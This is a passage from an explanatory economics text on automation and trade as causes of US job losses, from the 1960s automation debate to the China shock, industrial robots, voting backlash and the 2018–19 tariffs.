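- Further changes of definition in 1967 lowered it by 0.2 points.

Without them, he concluded, unemployment would not have fallen below about 4.9%.

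These are estimates for 1969, and 1.3 points of the 2.1-point decline had occurred by the end of 1965. The 1967 definitions cannot explain any of that early decline. Even if the 1965 change had taken full effect at once, 0.8 points would be left to explain. The draft presumably accounts for some of the rest, but American combat troops first landed in Vietnam in March 1965, and the government did not raise draft calls sharply until that summer. Killingsworth's objection is therefore much stronger against the story of the whole decade than against the test of 1964 and 1965.

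The war also complicates the question in a way his subtraction does not capture. About half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries. These jobs are poor evidence for the effect of tax cuts, since the government was buying the goods directly from factories that employed many less-educated workers. They are still evidence that such workers could do the jobs once someone paid for the output. The Triple Revolution memorandum had itself argued that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending.

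Killingsworth also cites the fall in employment of less educated men between 1965 and 1969, despite the boom. But there were fewer and fewer such men to employ. Workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 37.9% of the adult labour force in 1952 to 23.4% in 1965. As older workers retired and better educated ones replaced them, the number of less educated men in work could fall even if none of them had trouble finding a job.

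### What the Commission concluded

Congress had begun work on an official inquiry before the tax cut passed. At a U.S. Senate hearing in July 1964, the chairman said 26 witnesses had already testified on such proposals. In August, President Johnson signed the law creating the Commission, and its members met every month from January 1965. They included Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the presidents of the car workers' and communications workers' unions, and the heads of IBM and Polaroid.

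The Commission concluded that faster technological progress had not caused the high unemployment after the Korean War. It reasoned that unemployment rises unless output grows each year by roughly the growth in output per hour plus the growth in the labour force, less any fall in working hours. Output growth slowed from 5.2% a year between 1947 and 1953 to 2.4% between 1953 and 1960, while labour force growth rose from 1% a year to 1.5%. The Commission estimated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of output growth a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment.

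Those figures imply that output per worker grew by only about 1.3% a year in 1953–60 (2.4 plus 0.4, minus 1.5). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's remark that productivity was rising faster than usual in the late 1950s, but it supports the main conclusion, because a wave of automation should have made output per worker grow faster. This evidence is not decisive, since firms that are short of orders often keep more workers than they need, which lowers output per worker. Productivity growth did speed up over the longer run, with output per hour in the private economy rising by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965, compared with 2% over the previous 35 years. Much of the increase came from farming, and output per hour in the rest of the private economy grew by 2.5% a year.

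The Commission admitted that unemployment would also have been lower if productivity had grown more slowly, so by the but-for test rising productivity was a cause too. The members blamed demand partly because they thought it was the factor government could and should change, which is a judgement about policy as much as about causes. But the evidence also supports blaming demand. Productivity had also grown quickly in the years up to 1953, when unemployment was low, and it kept growing after 1964 as unemployment fell. Over the whole period, spending slowed and then recovered.

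The Commission attributed the number of people out of work mainly to total demand, but said that who was out of work depended partly on machines. Members summarized this as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Even in an economy with enough spending, a coal mine might still close in a town that had no other employer.

Their first recommendation was to use taxes and public spending to cut unemployment to 3.5% or less by the beginning of 1967. For people whom employers would still pass over, they wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with 500,000 public service jobs at a cost of perhaps $2 billion. They also proposed a computerised system for matching workers with vacancies, permanent help for families moving out of declining areas, and a study of a "negative income tax", which would pay people whose income fell below a set level.

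An income floor was also the main demand of the Triple Revolution memorandum, whose signers expected jobs to disappear. The Commission wanted one because some people cannot work even when jobs are plentiful, and rising productivity had made it affordable to support them. A government could have adopted the policy without deciding who was right about automation.

Union leaders on the Commission complained that the report lacked urgency, and two executives complained that it gave technology too little credit. They all agreed that the most important condition for adjusting to new machines was enough total income and employment. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books was less impressed, because economists had been teaching this for years.

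### Why the scare did little damage

Congress passed both a training act and a tax cut, so the government did not have to rely on one explanation of unemployment. The training act alone, at a few hundred million dollars, could not have made up for a spending shortfall of around $40 billion. With the tax cut as well, it mattered much less that many people had misjudged the cause. The training helped some workers regardless of why they had lost their jobs.

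The belief that automation was destroying jobs also led to no law restricting machines. In the 1930s, a similar belief had contributed to a climate in which industries could write limits on machinery into their codes. The Triple Revolution memorandum proposed using the government's licensing powers to regulate the speed of cybernation, though its signers ultimately wanted more automation, and the proposal was not adopted. The Commission rejected slowing productivity growth as "utterly self-defeating".

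The inquiry's timing was lucky. Its members met throughout 1965, while unemployment was falling, so they could see the disputed prediction come true. Had they reported a year earlier, with the rate near 5%, they would have had to choose between two interpretations of the same past statistics, and union leaders and company heads might not have agreed.

The success of the tax cut may have encouraged the opposite error. Killingsworth argues that it led economists to dismiss structural unemployment and delayed better employment policies for about ten years. Unemployment averaged 5.7 million people in the 1970s up to the time he wrote, twice the 1969 figure. In July 1978 the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers said that the government had to fight unemployment by targeting specific structural problems. The latest unemployment rate was 5.7%, almost exactly the rate when Heller told the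 Senate that a tax cut would be enough.

Killingsworth concedes that these totals do not prove him right. The labour force was also growing fast, as the Commission had forecast, and an economy can suffer from weak demand in one decade and mismatched skills in the next. Still, his complaint about how people had read the 1960s is fair. The tax cut showed that automation had not caused most of the unemployment of 1963, but some economists concluded from it that structural change would never be a serious problem.

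## American factory jobs after 2000: two opposite mistakes about trade and robots

American factories employed more than 19 million people at their peak in 1979 and nearly 18 million in 2000. By 2010 they employed 12.1 million. Hicks and Devaraj (2015), in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*, put the loss at 5,647,700 jobs, almost a third of the total. Factories usually rehire after a recession, but Susan Houseman points out in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018) that the expansion of the early 2000s was the first that did not restore all or most of the lost jobs.

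Two changes could explain the loss of American factory jobs after 2000. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of American manufactured imports rose from 10.9% that year to 23.1% in 2011. Economists call this the China shock, and it is the main example of a trade shock, a fast rise in imports that hits some industries and places much harder than others. Factories were also automating, and the number of industrial robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. Many economists and journalists blamed machines for the losses, while many voters and politicians blamed foreigners. Critics have accused both groups of blaming the wrong cause.

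### Estimates for Chinese imports

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, and compared them. A zone whose factories made furniture or toys faced much more Chinese competition than one whose factories made goods that China rarely exported. Because imports also rise and fall with American spending, the three economists predicted each zone's exposure from the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries, which presumably reflects changes inside China.

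"The China Syndrome" (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade cut the share of working-age people with factory jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. Imports rose by $1,839 per worker between 2000 and 2007, which implies a fall of 1.1 points. The actual fall was 2 points, so Chinese imports would account for 55% of it. The paper's more cautious estimate is 26%, or 982,000 jobs. That estimate counts only the roughly half of the rise in imports that the paper could trace to changes in China.

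A comparison of places cannot by itself give a national total, since it shows only how many more jobs the exposed zones lost than the others. The national loss is smaller than the comparison suggests if some of the work moved to less exposed zones, and larger if imports eliminated jobs everywhere. Autor and colleagues thought the country as a whole had lost jobs because Americans were buying far more from China than they sold to it. Some later estimates are a little lower. *You Autor Know*, a critique from the conservative think tank AEI, gives an example of two zones with different exposure, in which the more exposed zone has 1,677 fewer factory jobs using the original results and 1,477 fewer using a later set.

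*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) compared industries instead. It estimated that factories would have lost 560,000 fewer jobs between 1999 and 2011, about 10% of the decline, if China's share of the market had stopped growing. Including the factories that supplied the affected industries raises the estimate to 985,000 jobs, and including suppliers outside manufacturing as well raises it to almost 2 million.

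This method leaves out two opposite effects. Laid-off workers spend less, so other people lose their jobs, but some laid-off workers find work in industries that don't compete with imports. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for the second effect in local data and found almost no new jobs in those industries, and their estimate for the whole economy rose to 2.4 million lost jobs.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that the shock stopped growing in 2010, but that places exposed to it still had fewer factory jobs in 2019.

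### Robots and the slump

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) made the same kind of comparison for industrial robots. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points in the average zone relative to a zone with no exposure. The national effect is smaller because robots make goods cheaper for buyers everywhere. Using a model of trade between zones, they estimated it at 0.2 points, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot.

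MIT Sloan translates this estimate into about 400,000 jobs. It covers the whole economy from 1990, but even if all of those jobs had been factory jobs lost after 2000, they would be only 7% of the decline. Automation as a whole may have eliminated more jobs, because Acemoglu and Restrepo count only reprogrammable machines that need no operator, which leaves out textile looms, for example. They found no similar losses from other computer equipment, but Autor and colleagues found that manufacturing shrank more in zones with many routine jobs. According to Houseman, later work by the same three economists found no net loss of employment in such zones, and the effect of automation on factory work was strongest in the 1980s.

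The effect of weak demand is harder to isolate. By Houseman's count, factories lost 3.4 million jobs between 2000 and 2007, so roughly 2.2 million of the losses up to 2010 came with the Great Recession. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, blames a 10.3% fall in output over two years. But factories still had 1.5 million fewer jobs in 2016 than in 2007, so only about 0.7 million had come back. By this rough estimate, the slump caused between an eighth of the decade's losses, if only the jobs that came back are counted, and two fifths, if the missing jobs stayed away because demand had still not recovered.

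| Cause | Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, affected industries only | Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | 560,000 factory jobs (10%) |
| Chinese imports, with suppliers | Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | 985,000 factory jobs (17%) |
| Chinese imports, comparing places | Autor and colleagues | 2000–07 | 26% to 55% of the fall in the share of people with factory jobs |
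| Industrial robots | Acemoglu and Restrepo | 1990–2007 | About 400,000 jobs in the whole economy |
| Productivity growth | Hicks and Devaraj | 2000–10 | 88% of factory job losses |

These estimates do not add up to a single account, partly because the causes overlap. Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018), in *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, describe Marlin Steel, a Baltimore company that made wire baskets for bagel shops with 1950s equipment. Chinese competition brought it close to insolvency in 2001. The owner began buying modern machines, and the company's revenue, staff and wages all grew. Suppose a rival then lost orders to Marlin and laid people off. Marlin might not have automated without the Chinese imports, and it could not have taken the orders without the machines, so both would have caused the layoffs. Fort and colleagues doubt that anyone can divide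 the total decline in factory jobs cleanly between trade and technology.

### The Ball State study

The last row of the table comes from Ball State University in Indiana and is the main evidence in the case against the experts. Hicks and Devaraj calculated that producing the goods of 2010 at the output per worker of 2000 would have taken more than 20 million people. Factories employed 12.1 million, so productivity growth apparently accounted for the gap of more than 8 million jobs.

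They calculated percentages by treating the change in employment as the sum of changes in trade, domestic demand and productivity. Trade accounted for 13.4% of the losses and productivity for 87.8%, while growing demand offset 1.2%. They attributed about 750,000 lost jobs to trade, which is close to Acemoglu and colleagues' estimates for factories. The dispute is therefore mostly about what caused the remaining losses.

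They warned that the 8 million was only an illustration, since buyers would have wanted fewer goods if productivity had not made them cheaper. Hicks was less careful in *Trade Deals Won't Change Manufacturing Employment*, where he wrote that factory employment "has suffered only from the effects of economic and technological growth".

Houseman objects that the computer industry distorts the output figures. Statisticians adjust output for quality, so if buyers will pay 15% more for this year's computer than for last year's, 100 new computers count as 115 old ones. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes output per worker rise even when a factory needs just as many people to build each machine.

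Suppose a country has 100 factory workers. Ninety make tables and ten make computers, and each worker makes one product a year. Tables and computers cost the same. Over ten years, imports replace half the tables, and computers become eight times as good.

| | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Tables made | 90 | 45 |
| Workers making tables | 90 | 45 |
| Computers made | 10 | 10 |
| Workers making computers | 10 | 10 |
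| Computers, adjusted for quality | 10 | 80 |
| Total measured output | 100 | 125 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.0 | 2.3 |

At the productivity of 2000, producing 125 units would take 125 workers. The country has 55, so the Ball State method attributes the gap of 70 jobs to productivity. But imports caused all 45 job losses, and no machine replaced anyone.

Similarly, in the real figures, the computer industry accounts for 3.9 million of the study's 8.2 million unfilled jobs, more than five times the number it actually lost. Houseman calls this result absurd.

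Computers explain the 8.2 million figure better than the 88% figure. In the same study, productivity accounts for 90% of the losses in non-durable goods such as food, clothing and paper, which include no computers. The furniture industry lost 327,700 jobs while its output per worker rose by just 5.6%. Making 2010's furniture at 2000's productivity would have taken only 22,000 more people, about 7% of the jobs lost, yet the study attributes 81% of the losses to productivity. The shares for trade, demand and productivity add up to 100% in every industry, so productivity's share was probably whatever remained after the other two. It would then include any damage from imports that the trade figures missed.

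Houseman describes how imports affected one part of that industry, wooden bedroom and dining furniture, which takes a lot of skilled handwork and is hard to automate. Asian imports of this furniture surged from the late 1990s, and most of the large American plants that made it had closed by 2007.

Her own calculation addresses a slightly different question, why factory employment grew more slowly than other private employment between 1977 and 2016. Higher productivity growth in manufacturing accounts for 85% of that difference if the computer industry is included and 39% if it is excluded.

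### Did productivity speed up?

Some of Houseman's numbers could still support the Ball State view. Outside the computer industry, factory output grew by about 1.4% a year both from 1979 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2007. Factory employment fell by roughly half a percent a year in the first period and by 3% a year in the second. Growth in output per worker must therefore have risen from about 2% a year to more than 4%, which is what a wave of automation would produce.

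Closing plants can also raise output per worker, as it did in the car industry during the Depression. Suppose one furniture plant employs 80 people who make 40 tables by hand, and another employs 20 people who make 40 tables with machines. Together they make 0.8 tables per worker. If imports close the first plant, the average rises to 2, although nothing has changed at the second.

Output helps to distinguish automation from import competition, because machines that cut costs should let an industry sell more. In research that Houseman reviews, industries that invested heavily in computer equipment sometimes raised their productivity quickly, but their output fell and their employment fell even faster. Fort and colleagues found that output and jobs both declined in 52% of narrowly defined manufacturing industries between 2000 and 2007, compared with 23% between 1977 and 2000. Both results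 fit import competition better than automation. Transport equipment is an exception because its output rose while its employment fell, but the output figure is doubtful. American plants built nearly 5% fewer vehicles each year from 2000 to 2007, while the motor industry's quality-adjusted output grew by about 3.5% a year.

Campbell (2017), in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, makes the simpler objection that productivity was already growing before 2000, when the Ball State exercise begins. The same arithmetic for 1987 to 2000 implies that factory employment would have risen by 60% without productivity growth. Factory employment was fairly stable in the 1990s despite that growth, so rising productivity does not by itself explain why employment collapsed after 2000.

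Automation may well explain much of the slow decline in manufacturing's share of employment since the 1950s. But the evidence that trade caused the sudden loss of factory jobs after 2000 is stronger than the evidence that automation did, and the Ball State percentage does not change that.

The explanation given for job losses affects policy. Hicks and Devaraj recommended better schooling, lower corporate taxes and opposition to currency manipulation. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an existing government programme for people who lost their jobs to imports, reached few of them. Autor and colleagues estimated that imports raised disability payments per person in exposed zones by more than thirty times as much as payments under that programme. Most of the extra help therefore came through benefits that do not depend on what caused the job loss.

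### The case against the voters

Workers who fear machines may blame foreigners instead. *Misattributed Blame* (Wu 2021) tested this with the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large national survey. About 2,700 respondents described their jobs in their own words. Wu matched the descriptions to occupations and scored each occupation from 0 to 1 by the estimated probability that computers could take it over. The scores come from Frey and Osborne, who judged 70 occupations by hand with the help of machine-learning researchers and used an algorithm to rate the rest.

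Workers with higher scores were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration. In the simplest comparison, the odds of a more hostile answer were 2.1 times as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom on trade, and 2.3 times as high on immigration. Wu then controlled for education, income, age, gender, party, nationalism and feelings about other ethnic groups, as well as import competition in the worker's industry, whether employers could move the job abroad, and the share of immigrants in the district. The ratios fell to 1.4 for trade and 1.6 for immigration.

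If 30% of the workers at the lowest risk opposed trade agreements, about 37% of otherwise similar workers at the highest risk would. Most pairs of workers differ less in risk than this, so the usual difference in opposition is smaller. Risk made no clear difference to whether respondents thought the government should discourage companies from hiring abroad, perhaps because 70% of all respondents already thought it should.

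The same jobs can be easy both to automate and to move abroad, so workers at risk of automation might be right that trade threatens them. Wu therefore repeated the analysis for people in jobs that face little foreign competition, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The link between automation risk and opposition to trade was about as strong among them, which she takes as further evidence that people are misplacing blame.

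But a restaurant server can lose a job because of imports even though restaurants don't compete with them. When a furniture plant closes, its former workers eat out less. Autor and colleagues found that Chinese imports reduced employment outside manufacturing among people without a college education, who often hold jobs that computers could do. Wu controls for imports in the worker's own industry but not in the surrounding area. Wu's test is even weaker for immigration, because immigrants can apply for restaurant jobs.

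Unmeasured differences between workers are another possible explanation. The link with trade shrank by more than half when she added the controls, which suggests that much of it came from other characteristics of people in automatable jobs. A survey cannot measure all of these characteristics, and controlling for more of them might shrink the link further.

Her results for past automation are also ambiguous. People working in occupations that were already highly automated were more supportive of trade. Among people without a job, those whose last occupation had been highly automated were more hostile to trade and immigration. Wu suggests that the working group had survived automation, and perhaps gained from it, while many in the jobless group had lost their jobs to it. But self-interest could also explain both results, because workers in productive factories may benefit from exports and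 some of the jobless may have lost their jobs to imports. Wu could not control for import competition at the time of those job losses.

The survey's questions about trade and immigration also did not cover what people thought threatened their jobs, and a person can oppose trade agreements without believing that trade is the threat. The study therefore shows that people exposed to automation also tend to fear foreign competition. Misattribution would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove misattribution. Experiments that vary only the stated cause of a layoff, such as those by the political scientist Diana Mutz, come closer to a direct test.

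Her premise that trade explains only a small share of layoffs is more reasonable for the whole economy than for factories. If Chinese imports caused a quarter of the factory job losses after 2000, a former factory worker who blames those imports may well be right.

### Why foreigners are easier to blame

Even so, machines got little of the blame. The 2016 survey also asked what the most important problem facing the country was, and Wu found that only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

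One reason people may blame foreign workers more readily than machines is that foreigners form an out-group, people seen as outside one's own group. People who think they are competing with another group for scarce jobs tend to assume that its gains are their losses, and blaming outsiders can restore a sense of control. Malle and colleagues' theory of blame also requires an agent, and it is easier to see a foreign worker who now does the job as that agent than a welding machine.

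People also tend to like technology. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9% of Americans thought more emphasis on developing it would be bad. A 1983 government report found that unions usually accepted new equipment willingly, especially when their members would be unharmed or compensated. Many workers believe their company needs modern machines to survive. They also underestimate the risk to themselves. In 2016, two thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of human work within fifty years, but four fifths thought their own jobs would still exist.

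News coverage adds to the imbalance. A factory that moves abroad makes a visible story, but a machine that lets a company hire fewer people usually does not. One analysis of more than forty years of trade news found that bad news produced almost 40% more stories than good news.

Politicians also had reasons to prefer the foreign explanation. A tariff or a border wall is easy to describe, and few voters want a ban on better machines. Wu reports that Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate in 2016 to acknowledge the problem of automation, and that her campaign website mentioned it six times. Advisers to Donald Trump, who began imposing tariffs in 2018, denied that automation had contributed to the decline of manufacturing.

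None of this is fixed. Americans readily blamed machines in the 1930s and around 1960, when prominent people were doing the same.

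## How places hit by imports and robots voted, and the tariffs that followed

Donald Trump promised in 2016 to protect factory workers from foreign competition, and in 2018 he began raising tariffs. Lost factory jobs may have won him votes, and those votes may have led to the tariffs. Researchers have tested the first link by checking whether areas that lost more jobs to imports moved further towards him, or towards similar parties in Europe, than areas that lost fewer. They use "backlash" to mean a shift of votes or policy against trade, immigration, technology or governing parties after an economic loss.

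Some researchers have made the same comparison for robots. Hardly any politicians campaigned against robots, so if places with many robots also swung towards parties that attacked foreign competition, some voters may have backed a remedy for the wrong cause.

### Measuring the effect of imports on votes

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied American elections from 2000 to 2016. For each of 397 manufacturing industries, they first divided the growth in Chinese imports by the size of the American market for that industry's goods in 1991. If Americans had bought $50 billion of furniture that year and Chinese furniture imports then grew by $5 billion, the figure for furniture would be 10 percentage points.

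They then calculated each commuting zone's exposure to this competition from the share of its jobs in each industry in 2000. Suppose furniture provides 10% of the jobs in one zone and 2% in another, and neither has any other industry that competes with China. The first zone's exposure is 1 point (10% of 10) and the second's is 0.2 points. They used shares from 2000 because a zone whose furniture plants had all closed by 2010 would seem to have had little exposure if measured by its later shares.

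As in the studies of jobs, the economists kept only the part of import growth they could predict from Chinese sales to other rich countries, in this case eight, including Australia, Germany and Japan. China gained ground in much the same industries in all of them, which suggests that the main cause of the growth was cheaper and better Chinese goods.

Finally, they compared changes in votes between more and less exposed places, allowing for differences in region, population, types of jobs and past voting. They also controlled for the share of jobs in manufacturing, so they were mostly comparing factory towns with one another.

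Each extra point of exposure raised the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote by 1.7 points between 2000 and 2016. In the example, the first zone would have moved about 1.4 points further towards Trump than the second. If we rank all counties by exposure, one a quarter of the way from the top is 0.58 points more exposed than one a quarter of the way from the bottom, so it moved about 1 point further.

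A 1-point effect is small compared with the variation between counties, where the change in the Republican share had a standard deviation of 10 points, but it can decide a close election. The economists calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency. Their calculation assumes that imports affected the election only through local vote shares.

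The estimate is also uncertain. It narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and it was more than twice as large, at 3.9 points, before the economists controlled for differences between regions of the country. Researchers call this method a shift-share design, and *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) lists articles in political science journals that use it, several of them about trade shocks. According to *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018), the method works if China's gains vary more or less at random across many industries and no single industry matters much to the average zone. This condition would fail if China advanced most in industries based in places that were already turning Republican, such as Southern towns that made textiles. Controls for region and earlier votes reduce this problem but probably don't remove it.

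### Which party gained

By 2010 a congressional district with high exposure to Chinese imports was about 12 percentage points more likely to elect a Republican than one with low exposure, yet the Republican share of the vote had not risen more in high-exposure districts. Autor and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the result, and lost some in safe ones. The gains went to conservative Republicans, and moderate Democrats lost the most. These effects do not appear before the 2010 election, although Chinese imports had been growing fast since 2001.

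The Republicans had supported free trade since the 1950s, so they were an odd choice for voters angry about imports. But party may have mattered less than it seems. Work cited by Autor and colleagues found that members of Congress from exposed districts became more likely to vote for protectionist bills regardless of party, especially in competitive seats. Other economists found that counties facing more Chinese competition moved towards the Democrats in congressional elections between 2002 and 2010. Losses from imports can therefore help different parties at different times, depending on who is in office and what each party offers.

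European voters have more parties to choose from, including some that openly combine nationalism with opposition to free trade. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, applied the method to 76 general elections in fifteen Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured the growth in Chinese imports per worker in each region over the two years before an election, and used Chinese sales to the United States to isolate the growth caused by changes inside China. They compared each region only with others in the same country at the same election, so a national recession or an unpopular prime minister cannot explain the results.

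A gap of 50 euros per worker, roughly the difference between regions with high and low exposure, raised the vote for radical-right parties by about 0.7 percentage points. These parties, which included France's National Front and Italy's Northern League, averaged 5% of the vote. In relative terms, this effect is much larger than the American one.

Colantone and Stanig also used survey answers from about 60,000 people. Those in exposed regions were more likely to have voted for the radical right, and the effect was about as strong among service workers and public employees as among others, so a teacher in a textile town seems to react to what is happening to the town. The survey estimate is smaller than the regional one, with the same 50-euro gap raising the chance of a radical-right vote by only about 0.2 points. Some people may not admit to such a vote, which would lower the survey estimate,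 but the regional estimate may also be too high.

In *A Popular Backlash Against Globalization?*, a review of this research, Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2024) report that import competition did not help left-wing parties that wanted both trade protection and more generous welfare. They find this puzzling, since people who lose from trade would seem to gain the most from redistribution. They suggest that voters had stopped believing promises of compensation, and that middle-class supporters of the radical right liked its promises of lower taxes. Left-wing parties opposed to globalisation gained more where governments had cut public spending after 2008.

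### Robots moved votes in the same direction

In *We Were the Robots* (2019), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig used the same approach to study industrial robots in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured each region's exposure by combining its earlier industry mix with the number of robots those industries later installed. They used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to isolate the part of adoption driven by outside forces. Regions more exposed to robots gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties.

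Studies that measure people's exposure to robots by their current occupation, as Wu's American survey did, miss those who have already lost jobs to robots, such as a welder who now drives a delivery van. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) instead used people's characteristics to predict which occupations they would probably have had before the robots came. They combined those predictions with how easily machines could do each occupation's work and how fast the country was installing robots to give each person an exposure score. People with higher scores were more likely to support the radical right. This remained true after controls for attitudes to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation, so the result did not simply reflect the effect of imports.

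Colantone and colleagues cite a 2018 study of the United States by Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen among those that found similar effects of automation when comparing regions.

Automation therefore seems to have moved votes to the nationalist right, at least in Western Europe, even though few politicians there or in the United States were attacking automation. It is less clear that the voters were blaming the wrong thing, because election results don't show why people voted as they did. Three welders who lost their jobs to robots could all vote for a party that wants tariffs, each for a different reason. One might wrongly believe that he lost his job to Chinese imports. Another might know it was a robot, but think tariffs would bring the factory enough orders to hire him back. The third might not care about tariffs and be voting against the government or immigration.

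Colantone and colleagues similarly argue that voters need not know what caused their troubles to support a party that opposes globalisation, and that even researchers find the causes hard to tell apart. There is also evidence that people see trade protection as a remedy for job losses whatever caused them. Votes for these parties are therefore weaker evidence that people blame trade for their troubles. But wrongly blaming trade is still harmful, because tariffs don't address job losses caused by robots.

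The difference also affects what governments could afford to do. Colantone told Bocconi University, where he works, that import competition had sent whole industrial districts into decline, while firms that adopt robots tend to be successful. In principle, those firms' profits could pay for redistribution and rebuilding regional economies. Blaming foreigners for both kinds of job loss gives a party no reason to tax those firms.

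### Economic loss or loss of status

Comparisons of places don't show whose votes changed. The people who lost their jobs may have turned to Trump, their neighbours may have done so, or younger Democrats may have moved away. Even large economic shocks may have little effect on opinions about trade itself. Most Americans did not turn against globalisation in the years after 2000, though scepticism became more partisan.

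The effect also differs by race. Leonardo Baccini and Stephen Weymouth (2021) studied factory layoffs, rather than imports or robots, in three presidential elections. Where layoffs were high, white voters were more likely to support Republican challengers, while Black voters were more likely to vote for Democrats. They argue that the decline of manufacturing threatened white Americans' status as the dominant group, so white voters saw the layoffs as a sign of national decline.

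Autor and colleagues found a similar pattern in congressional elections. Import competition made counties with a white majority more likely to elect conservative Republicans. In the other counties, high exposure raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by about 21 percentage points. Few counties are in the second group, and the economists warn that splitting the data increases the risk of chance findings. Still, if both patterns are real, losing jobs to imports does not by itself push people to the right, and how they interpret the loss also matters.

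In a 2018 paper on Trump's first victory, the political scientist Diana Mutz used a survey that had questioned the same Americans in 2012 and 2016. She found that changes in their personal finances had little effect on whom they supported. Those who switched were moved more by issues such as America's standing in the world and the country's growing racial diversity. She concluded that the threat to white Americans' status explained the result better than economic hardship did. If she is right, most of the voters who moved to Trump had not been made poorer by imports or machines.

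Her evidence follows individuals, which gives it one advantage over a comparison of places, but it doesn't rule out the economic explanation. A public employee whose town loses its main factory may see no change in her own pay, and Colantone and Stanig's results suggest that such people do change their votes. Work on job insecurity by the political scientists James Bisbee and Peter Rosendorff also suggests that a worker can fear losing his job, and know how hard it would be to find another, long before his income falls. A question about personal finances would not detect that worry.

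Economic loss can also cause concern about status. Suppose a town loses its factory, its residents come to feel that people like them no longer count, and they vote for Trump for that reason. Mutz would be right about their motive, but the closure would still be a cause of their votes, because they would not have voted that way if the factory had stayed. For this reason, Colantone and colleagues treat economic and cultural explanations as parts of one account. Autor and colleagues likewise say that they cannot separate competition for public money from a stronger sense of group identity.

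Imports and robots probably shifted at most a few votes in every hundred, and cultural attitudes probably affected which way those votes moved. Nobody seems to have shown how many of these voters misunderstood why jobs had disappeared.

### The tariffs of 2018–19 and jobs

The average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3.1% to 21% between 2018 and 2019. One of the administration's stated aims was to bring back American manufacturing. China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8% to 21.8%, and other countries also retaliated. The American government then paid farmers more than $23 billion to make up for lost exports.

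*Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) examined how the tariffs affected local employment and voting. It classed a commuting zone as protected if many of its people worked in industries whose foreign competitors faced higher US tariffs, and as exposed to retaliation if many worked in industries hit by other countries' tariffs. It tracked employment until the end of 2023, which gave firms five years to adjust, and votes in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

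| Policy | Effect on the share of people in work, 2018–23 | Effect on Trump's share of the two-party vote, 2020 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American tariffs on imports | +0.07 points | +0.81 points |
| Foreign retaliation | −0.01 points | −0.07 points |
| Payments to farmers | +0.003 points | +0.04 points |

These are effects at average levels of exposure. The first employment figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 0.2, so a small benefit is possible, but not one large enough to revive factory towns. Retaliation reduced employment at first, especially in farming, but the effect faded.

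Comparing zones could miss new factories that opened in places where the industry had not existed, so the economists also compared industries across the whole country. They again found no gain in jobs.

The tariffs reduced imports from the countries they targeted, and American firms in protected industries sold more, but at least half of the increase in sales came from higher prices. Firms also raised their spending on machinery by considerably more than on wages, so a policy meant to protect workers from foreign competition may have encouraged some firms to automate. Local incomes rose slightly in the first two years, and about two thirds of that gain went to owners of businesses and other capital.

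Chinese imports had cost American factory towns many jobs after 2000, so blaming the wrong cause was not the main reason the tariffs failed. Removing a cause of job losses does not always bring the jobs back. If a furniture plant closed in 2004, by 2018 its owners had sold the equipment and its workers had retired, moved or found other jobs. A tariff could make Chinese furniture more expensive, but a firm that expanded in response could build a more automated plant in another state.

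### Votes without jobs

Trump gained votes in the protected zones anyway. Autor and colleagues estimate that without the trade war's effect on votes, he would have lost Michigan and Wisconsin in 2024. He would still have won Pennsylvania by only about 4,000 votes, which would have been enough to win the election.

The main reason for caution is that the tariffs mostly protected industries that Chinese competition had already damaged. Zones with those industries had been moving towards the Republicans for years, and the earlier causes may explain some of the later shift. The economists adjusted for each zone's trend between 2012 and 2016, but this solves the problem only if the trend stayed steady. Earlier studies also disagreed. Two found that foreign retaliation hurt the Republicans badly in the 2018 congressional elections, while another found that import tariffs helped Trump modestly in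 2020 but that retaliation cancelled most of the gain.

The votes may have been a response to the tariffs, but the economists found little sign that voters believed the policy was working. People in protected zones were no more likely than others to say that their household income had risen. In a national poll from August 2019, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60% agreed that American consumers were paying for them and 37% thought they hurt the United States more than China. Similarly, about three quarters of Midwestern farmers said that farmers bore the brunt of China's tariffs, but only 30% opposed American tariff policy towards China.

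These answers do not completely rule out a mistaken belief, because the survey question was about household income. A person can see no change in her own income and still think that the tariffs saved jobs at a plant across town or will bring jobs back in ten years.

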